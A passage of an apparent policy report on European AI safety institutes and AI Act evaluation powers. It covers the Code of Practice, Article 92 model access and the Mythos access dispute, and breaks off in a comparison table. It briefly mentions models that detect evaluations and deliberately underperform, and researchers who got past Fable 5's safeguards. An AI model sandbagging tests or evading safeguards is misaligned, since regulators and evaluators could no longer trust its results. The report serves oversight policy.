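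INESIA is not a separate legal entity, as Wählisch notes, so it cannot hold powers over companies, employ researchers or sign a contract with a developer in its own name. One of its members, or the French state, must do these things. The arrangement let France start quickly with experienced testers. LNE alone reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language processing and robotics. But a developer that wants to know who will see its data has to ask about four organisations and the two government departments that lead them.

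INESIA is an advisory body like the German institute on the first two questions, but it differs on the third. Supporting regulation is one of its three official missions, along with evaluating the reliability of models and securing advanced ones, whereas Germany describes its institute as distinct from enforcement.

French plans for the AI Act fit this pattern. In September 2025 the Directorate General for Enterprise published a draft list of 17 market surveillance authorities, all of them existing bodies. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the site AI-Regulation.com, the data protection authority would supervise 15 uses of AI, the consumer protection directorate 14 and the audiovisual regulator 7. The last two would share supervision of almost all their uses with at least one other authority.

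Because so many authorities could not all recruit their own AI specialists, the draft would create a shared pool of experts from ANSSI and PEReN, both members of INESIA, to help the authorities check whether AI systems comply. In Germany, by contrast, enforcement agencies provide the institute's first experts. The Directorate General for Enterprise would also represent France on the AI Board and coordinate the strategic side of enforcement, while continuing to help lead INESIA.

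France had not formally designated its authorities by early 2026, more than five months after the deadline. The government had drafted the provisions in a wider bill on EU law but removed them before the bill went to parliament. No later designation is confirmed, so the list of 17 is best read as a plan. The four members of INESIA can test models in the meantime, but the expert pool cannot support authorities until they are designated.

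### Spain's agency is a supervisor

Spain's AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is a regulator rather than a safety institute. The Spanish government approved its statute in August 2023, before the UK and the United States announced their institutes. The statute charges AESIA with carrying out the inspections and imposing the sanctions that EU law on AI assigns to it. It also charges the agency with advising and training companies and public bodies, which may be why some lists count it as a safety institute.

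Regulators commonly give this kind of advice. The Federal Network Agency runs a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act but is still a market surveillance authority. AESIA also helps companies comply, but its purpose is to supervise them.

In mid-2026, Spain's designation of its authorities still awaited a final national decision, so AESIA's mandate went beyond the powers it formally held under the Act. AESIA was still a supervisor, though its powers were incomplete, whereas a safety institute with a non-regulatory mandate is not meant to acquire such powers at all.

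### The institutes compared

Few other member states appear to have set up a national institute as Germany has. Wählisch's September 2026 list of comparable institutes included only two from inside the EU, France's and the EU's own. A short list in a commentary can miss a small unit in a ministry or university, so other governments may also have begun. Germany's is the only clear case of a new national institute in the EU in 2026.

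| Body | Mandate | Host | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German institute | Testing and advice, no regulation | BSI and the Federal Network Agency | None announced | No number announced |
| INESIA (France) | Testing, security of advanced models, support for regulators | Four existing bodies under joint leadership | Support from the France 2030 investment programme | Employees of its members |
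| AESIA (Spain) | Supervision and enforcement, with some advice | None, as it is an agency in its own right | Its own | Its own |

The supervisor is the only body in the table with its own budget and staff. The German and French institutes depend on organisations with other duties, so their capacity can shrink when those duties grow. This could happen in Germany from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply and the Federal Network Agency will need AI specialists for its own enforcement work.

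### What EU law leaves to member states

The AI Act neither requires nor forbids member states to set up a safety institute. Article 70 does require national competent authorities to work independently and impartially, and to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. A state may use an institute's experts to strengthen its authorities, as France plans to do, but the words "permanently available" suggest that occasionally lending specialists would not meet the requirement.

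Member states have the most freedom in national security. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect their powers in this area, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. A government can therefore give a national security task to an intelligence service, a safety institute or a private company. The article also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

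The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption. If an intelligence service passes its analysis tool to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to the new use. The Act also applies to a product that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It does not treat ordinary policing as national security, which is why it has separate rules for law enforcement.

The exemption also refers to AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. A company that offers a model on the EU market keeps its duties as a provider even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. So the Commission may supervise a model under the AI Act while a national institute studies the same model for its government's security council.

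The Act defines systemic risk in terms of the EU market, not the exposure of any single state. Pralle and colleagues see this as a reason for a country to have its own institute. Suppose a model is unusually good at attacking control software that only one country's power stations use. That country's government would want to know at once, whether or not the threat mattered to the rest of the EU.

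Article 2(3) protects a state's freedom to act, but it does not give an institute any right to see a model. A government would need its own law to force developers to hand one over, and EU law might still apply to that law even if its purpose was national security. In the *Privacy International* case of 2020, the Court of Justice considered a British rule that made telecommunications companies pass data to the intelligence agencies. The relevant EU directive excluded state security, yet the Court held that it still covered the duty on the companies. The Court distinguished such duties from measures that a state carries out itself without imposing obligations on companies. The AI Act's exclusion is worded more broadly than the directive's, so the Court might decide differently about a compulsory model test.

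## Evaluation, conformity assessment and who may carry them out

Four activities under the AI Act are called testing. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate those models themselves, and providers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to bring in external evaluators. The AI Office can conduct compulsory evaluations of the same models. High-risk systems go through a conformity assessment, which has its own testers and rules.

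| Activity | Who does it | When | Access | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's evaluation (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Throughout the model's life | Complete | Fulfils a legal duty but brings no approval |
| External evaluation (Code of Practice) | Independent evaluator that the provider appoints | Mainly before release | "Adequate" access, arranged by the provider | Gives the AI Office evidence |
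| AI Office evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | When documents are not enough, or a systemic risk needs investigation | Whatever the Commission specifies, including model weights | Can lead to mitigation or withdrawal; refusing access can lead to a fine |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider or notified body | Before sale, and again after a substantial change | Documents and data, with the trained model as a last resort | The system cannot lawfully go on sale without it |

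Only conformity assessment is a condition of sale. The EU does not license general-purpose models, so a provider decides when its model is ready, and the Commission monitors whether the provider has met its duties.

### The provider's own evaluation

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article does not list specific tests or set a pass mark.

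The Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which it breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are accurate within the test setting, which requires a large enough sample and test questions that the model has not seen in training. It has external validity if the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

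The chapter also covers two ways a test can underestimate a model. A poorly designed test may miss abilities that better prompts or tools would reveal, so the chapter describes "elicitation", technical work to bring out everything the model can do. A model may also detect an evaluation and deliberately perform worse, which the chapter classes as a form of deception. Methods that measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight count towards internal validity.

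Signatories to the Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. A provider that does not sign has the same duty under Article 55 but must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. In either case, a good evaluation result does not bind the Commission. A provider that neglects the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for most breaches involving AI systems.

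### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

A provider knows its model better than anyone else but has a commercial interest in the evaluation's result. Article 55 does not expressly require an outside test, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, summarises the requirement in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the provider has made reasonable efforts and still cannot find an evaluator.

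During the Code's drafting, the think tank interface proposed a stricter rule that would have let providers skip the outside assessment only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code also exempts comparably safe models. Providers therefore don't have to repeat much the same test on similar models, but they are also the first to judge whether the models are similar.

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. The definition does not require the evaluator to be private or based in the EU.

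Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, and the Future of Life Institute lists some examples:

- activations, the values inside the network as it processes an input;
- gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output;
- logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next piece of text;
- chains of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers;
- the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures.

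Access to a version with fewer safeguards can change what a test measures. If the public version refuses to help design a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time. To find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them, the evaluator needs a version that does not refuse. However, the list only gives examples, so a provider and an evaluator can still disagree about what a particular test requires.

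Under the Code, a provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's systemic risks and what the provider has done about them. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available reports from external evaluations. The AI Office can therefore read the evaluator's own findings instead of relying on the provider's summary. The evaluator cannot block a release, but a worrying report could prompt the AI Office to ask questions or open its own evaluation.

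It is not yet clear who counts as a qualified evaluator. In its *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on independence and qualification requirements, planned for mid-July. Under the action plan published on 7 July, the Commission is to propose criteria for external evaluators. interface had wanted the AI Office to go further and accredit them. With published criteria alone, each provider would still decide whether its chosen evaluator met them, whereas under accreditation the AI Office would decide before the provider chose.

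### How an AI Office evaluation works

An evaluation under Article 92 does not depend on the Code or the provider's consent. The article sets out when the AI Office may evaluate a model, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical rules. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

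The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must request documents first. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. In that case, it is not required to request documents first. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and such a complaint may also lead to an inquiry.

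The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board can advise against the evaluation but cannot veto it. Because every member state has a seat, all 27 governments may learn of an evaluation before it begins. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

The AI Office can do the testing itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can select them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

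All these experts need relevant expertise, the ability to work objectively and independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. To assess independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The provider can object to an appointment, but the Commission decides. Under the regulation, it can dismiss an expert over an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

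The Commission requests access to a model through a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. Access can range from an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model, to the source code and the weights (the numerical values the model learns in training). It can also include the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and more if the evaluation requires it.

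In feedback on the draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the depth of access to a model affects both the rigour of an evaluation and how much others can trust its findings. A tester who has the model's weights, rather than only the ability to send it questions, can look for abilities that its answers do not reveal, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

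The final regulation also lets the Commission set minimum connection speeds, so a provider cannot technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, the provider could work out which dangers the AI Office was investigating, or train the model to do well on the same questions.

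**Consequences.** A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give the Commission access to its model for an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to take measures to reduce it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply in writing.

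In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission has said that these measures include an order to keep a model off the market.

Technology companies dispute that the rules apply before a model's release, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. The Act supports their view by exempting research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The European Commission maintains in *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that providers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before market launch. A provider could accept that duty and still deny that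 the AI Office may demand access to an unreleased model.

### The scientific panel's qualified alert

Article 90 lets the scientific panel formally start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk, for instance when a model has passed the computation threshold but its provider has not reported it. The alert must name the provider's contact point and give the facts and reasons behind it.

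Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must vote for it, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The Office must inform the AI Board before it acts, and consult the Board if it wants an evaluation.

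The panel has no investigative powers of its own. If it needs confidential information from a provider, the member in charge of the task needs the support of at least a third of the panel to ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only that member and up to two colleagues may see the information. This protects trade secrets, but most of the panel would have to vote on an alert without seeing all the evidence.

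An alert is therefore most useful when the danger is visible from outside, for example in published research or in the behaviour of a model that anyone can use. The majority requirement makes frivolous alerts unlikely, but it could delay a justified one if only a few members know the subject well.

### Conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The conformity assessment of a high-risk system covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy when the system is used as the provider intends. A systemic risk evaluation checks for dangerous abilities that a model might show in any product. A recruitment tool could therefore pass its conformity assessment even if the model underneath it could help a hacker.

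Notifying authorities approve independent bodies, called notified bodies, for this work, but most Annex III systems will never go through one. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows that providers assess their own systems in every Annex III field except biometrics, including employment, education and migration. The Spanish company in the earlier example would therefore assess its own hiring tool. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these fields, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

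For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. If neither exists, it must use a notified body. When a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it both approves the system before use and supervises it afterwards.

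Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. The AI Omnibus clarified that manufacturers do not have to use a notified body merely because a product has a high-risk AI component, if the product law does not require one. Notified bodies already working under these product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

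A notified body works mainly from the provider's technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can require further tests or run them itself, but it gets access to the trained model only when other reasonable means have failed. A system that passes receives a certificate valid for up to five years for products and four for Annex III systems. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

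Article 82 lets a market surveillance authority require changes to a system that complies fully but still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A certificate therefore allows a provider to sell the system, but the authority can still act against it later.

The AI Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for the conformity assessment of high-risk systems that fall under its exclusive competence and need an outside assessment. The Commission must pass this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. Most such cases will probably involve biometric systems, because providers assess other Annex III systems themselves and the same-provider rule excludes medical devices and similar products.

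### The AI Office's staff and other sources of expertise

The number of models the AI Office can evaluate depends on its staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan put the unit's staff at 36 in late July.

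The reports do not explain the difference, which could reflect when the count was made or who was counted as a member of the unit. On any of these figures, the unit makes up a little over a quarter of the AI Office. Virkkunen said that most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit may therefore depend more on outside experts for subjects such as biology, where a poorly designed test can miss a danger or exaggerate it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

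The Union AI testing support structures under Article 84 could also help. They perform the tasks that general EU product law gives to public testing facilities, which include testing products at the request of authorities, giving advice and developing new methods of analysis. The AI Board, the Commission and market surveillance authorities can ask them for independent technical or scientific advice. A national authority without its own laboratory could have a suspicious system tested there, but would still decide for itself whether the system broke the law.

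National authorities can also ask the scientific panel to help with their enforcement work. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries. The member state may have to pay a fee.

### Could a national institute qualify?

The Code's definition of an external evaluator does not exclude government institutes. A state-funded institute does not depend financially on the provider, and it may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. The UK institute could also qualify, unless the Commission's future criteria add a location requirement.

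Legal form is a more immediate obstacle. The definition covers only a "natural or legal person", which rules out INESIA and, for now, the German institute. An organisation behind the institute, such as LNE or BSI, could sign the contract instead, but the provider might then be contracting with an enforcer.

An institute also needs the provider to choose it. Bertuzzi reported that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had favoured evaluation by the UK institute because it has no regulatory power. The Code weakens that advantage, because Measure 7.4 requires a signatory that relies on the UK institute as its external evaluator to send any available report to the AI Office, which is a regulator.

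An appointment under Article 92 is harder to obtain. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's ownership, governance and personnel, which suggests that organisations can be appointed as well as individuals. But the contracts that give an institute its experience also count against it. An institute that tested a developer's new model in spring under a cooperation agreement would have to disclose that relationship if the Commission wanted to appoint it in autumn. The Commission could still appoint it, but the developer would have grounds to question its independence.

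The Commission could appoint individual researchers from an institute instead. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and cannot hand their work to an employer or colleague. The rules bar them from working for a provider or having any contract with one that could affect their independence, but do not expressly exclude researchers whose institute has such a contract. Researchers from outside the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area can hold up to a fifth of the seats, so a British specialist could in principle join the panel and carry out an evaluation.

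Divided loyalty is a problem for both institutes and individuals. An institute exists to inform its own government, but an appointed expert works for the Commission and must keep what it learns confidential. The institute would need to agree in advance on what the expert could report and to whom.

An institute could also apply to become a notified body, but this would suit it less well. A notified body must have legal personality under the law of a member state and enough permanent staff. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it must not offer consultancy that could compromise its independence. An institute in this role would check products against fixed requirements, whereas the institutes were created to study what the newest models can do.

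### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The Commission wants more of this expertise inside the EU. In its action plan, it notes that most leading organisations that test models for providers before release are based elsewhere. It promises a call for proposals to establish an "EU evaluation capacity", which must cover cybersecurity and may also examine risks from biotechnology. The Commission expects the capacity to be operational in 2027.

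The new body would evaluate models and their safeguards as an external evaluator under the Code of Practice. Providers could use it to meet their commitments, and the AI Office would receive evidence from a European source. Under the plan, the body will not be a conformity assessment body and will support compliance only through its evaluations. It could report that a safeguard failed, but it could not certify the model, approve its release or fine the provider.

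The plan does not specify who will run the new body. It says the capacity should build on knowledge emerging in the member states, so national institutes or their members might take part. But work for providers could make it harder for the Commission to appoint the same body under Article 92, since recent contracts count in the assessment of independence. The Commission would have to separate the two kinds of work or keep other experts available for compulsory evaluations.

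The same plan includes a testing platform with a different purpose. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, were to develop it in the last quarter of 2026. Organisations that want to defend themselves with AI, such as operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities, would use it. They would arrange their own access to a model, use their own tools and pay their own costs. ENISA would control access to the platform and combine the results.

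Some tests would take place in "cyber ranges", which are simulated copies of real networks. An electricity company could use one to test whether a model can find weaknesses in the company's control systems, without putting the real grid at risk. The evaluation capacity would assess whether the same model could help someone attack the grid, and whether the provider's safeguards would prevent it. A model that does very well on the platform may deserve closer attention from the evaluation capacity, because attackers can use the same skills to find weaknesses.

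## Voluntary and compulsory access to models

A safety institute usually tests a model with the developer's agreement. The two sides decide which version the institute will see, for how long and for what purpose, and what it may publish. A regulator with the right legal powers can order access on terms it sets, and can fine a developer that refuses. The difference is less clear in practice, because a developer may agree to a request when it knows an order could follow.

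The Commission has been able to issue such orders to model providers only since 2 August 2026. The best-documented dispute over access, about Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, began four months earlier, when EU bodies could only request access.

### What the Commission can order

Article 92 provides the power to test a model directly. Article 91 covers information, Article 93 covers corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines. These provisions apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

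Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Documents show what a provider tested and found, but they are much less useful for finding a danger that the provider missed, so the Commission may also need access to the model.

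Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its ordinary duties, such as having a copyright policy. After an evaluation, it can also require the provider to reduce risks, or to withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to customers who already have the model. A recall is practical when the model runs on the provider's own servers, but a provider cannot retrieve copies of weights it has published.

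The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

**Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
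- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider for withholding information even if the model is safe. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made, including those under the Code of Practice.

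Further draft rules on procedure, described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would set a five-year limitation period for fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a total of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers.

### Mythos and the UK institute

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because attackers could use its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company gave selected technology and security companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix vulnerabilities first.

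The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks. It used two main types of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In attack simulations, it has to complete a long series of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations.

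Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain drew a lesson for the EU from this episode in an article summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. He noted that the UK institute published its results within six days, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The UK government then wrote to business leaders about the threat.

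A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In February the institute had estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. At such a pace, an authority that waits several months for access may be studying a model that others have already overtaken.

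### The EU's wait for access

In April, the Commission received information about Mythos but no access to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute newsletter, Anthropic briefed the Commission on the technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks. The company was already in regular contact with the AI Office because it had signed the Code of Practice. Even a detailed and honest briefing does not let its recipients run their own tests.

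The disagreement was public by early May. LaCasse wrote in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At the Parliament's hearing on 6 May, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed.

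About three weeks later, after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited it to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks had turned to the terms of secure access, and a source at ENISA who said nothing was confirmed.

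Some of this delay was reasonable, because a careless arrangement could have exposed a powerful hacking tool to theft. The UK institute had worked with developers' models for years and probably had fewer of these questions left to settle.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

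Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive based on national security authorities. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

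Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software weaknesses. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is one side of a dispute, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

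The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, but was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

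While the order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully have given ENISA access, even if the two had agreed on terms. The order's wording also covered British nationals at the UK institute, so a good relationship with Anthropic would not have protected the institute's access.

The Commission's new powers would not fully solve this problem. If the Commission ordered access to a model while a similar American ban was in force, it could threaten the provider with a fine but could not lift the ban. The provider would have to disobey either the Commission or the US government.

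### Where access stands

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners in June. The EU had waited slightly more than five months since the announcement of Mythos Preview.

The two sides had spent much of the summer negotiating how extensively ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA did not yet have access to Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. As last confirmed, the agency can test one generation of the model, and access to later ones depends on further agreement.

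The Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests an agreement rather than an order. But by then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than five weeks. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the company had made its offer two months before they began, and the American order had delayed access in between. It is unclear from the dates alone how much each factor mattered.

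ENISA's access is also different from an evaluation by the AI Office. ENISA supports the EU's cyber defences and cannot fine a model provider under the AI Act. To check whether Anthropic meets its duties as a provider, the AI Office has to use its own powers or reach its own agreement with the company.

### OpenAI's offer to the Commission

While Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer in the week of 11 May. He said the aim was to help Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure defend themselves. LaCasse reported that OpenAI had also begun to contact member states.

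The Commission and OpenAI were still in talks at that point, although the headline of LaCasse's article called this a grant of access. Confirmed access came later and went to ENISA. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quoted Regnier as saying that the agency had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Mythos 5.

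The two companies faced different incentives. Anthropic had designed its release for a small group of trusted users, and each new user added some risk of theft or misuse. OpenAI could present itself as the more cooperative supplier while a competitor faced public criticism. Competition can therefore lead developers to offer access without a legal order, but they still decide when to offer it and which model to include.

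### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, described the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have their documentation ready.

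Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview with Euractiv published two days later, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests fell into two groups.

| Subject | Recipients | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the "most advanced" models, number and names not public | Protection against theft of the model, access for external evaluators, responses to outside safety recommendations, monitoring after release |
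| Copyright | More than 30 companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

The security questions covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop humans or AI from stealing a model. The requests followed several security incidents at large AI laboratories, including the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Some providers did not receive these questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

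The copyright questions went to companies that had already failed to cooperate, by not publishing the required summary of their training data or not answering informal enquiries.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but must obey a formal decision.

The law is stricter for models, because Article 91 refers only to a "request" and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. In practice, the Commission appears to proceed in two steps. Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not reply. A provider that ignored the August letter would therefore probably receive a more formal demand before facing a fine.

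No fine, model evaluation or other formal result of these requests is publicly known, but the AI Office may still be reading the answers or may have settled its concerns privately. Mätzler noted that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These channels give it information that does not depend on a provider's willingness to share.

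The AI Office's question about external evaluators links the two kinds of access, because the Office used a legal power to ask how much access developers voluntarily give others. A developer that refuses to give a safety institute access may now have to explain to a regulator how its model is independently tested.

### The argument for keeping institutes and regulators apart

The case for separation usually runs as follows:

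1. Companies share more with bodies that cannot punish them.
2. An institute that passes its findings to a regulator loses that trust.
3. Institutes and regulators should therefore stay apart.

Before the German institute existed, the German digital industry association Bitkom published a position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, that asked for an institute explicitly without a regulatory mandate. The institute would research advanced models and their effects on national security, and leave consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. Bitkom argued that this focus would protect the institute's technical reputation and help it resist political pressure.

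Bitkom attributes the UK institute's voluntary access to its competence and research record, not to its inability to punish developers. It says companies let the institute test unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. The association also lists secure technical infrastructure as a condition of access, and it wants the German institute to coordinate closely with the AI Office. Many of Bitkom's members are companies that the AI Act regulates, so its preference for an institute without powers is unsurprising. But its explanation of voluntary access means that such an institute would still have to earn that access.

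### Do companies share more with bodies that cannot punish them?

The Mythos case seems at first to support this claim. The UK institute had access to the model in April, while the AI Office, which was about to gain the power to fine, received only briefings. Leading developers had also said they preferred the UK institute because it was not a regulator.

Other cases fit less well:

| Body | Power over developers | Access |
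|---|---|---|
| UK institute | None | Early access to Mythos Preview, and testing of Fable 5's safeguards before release |
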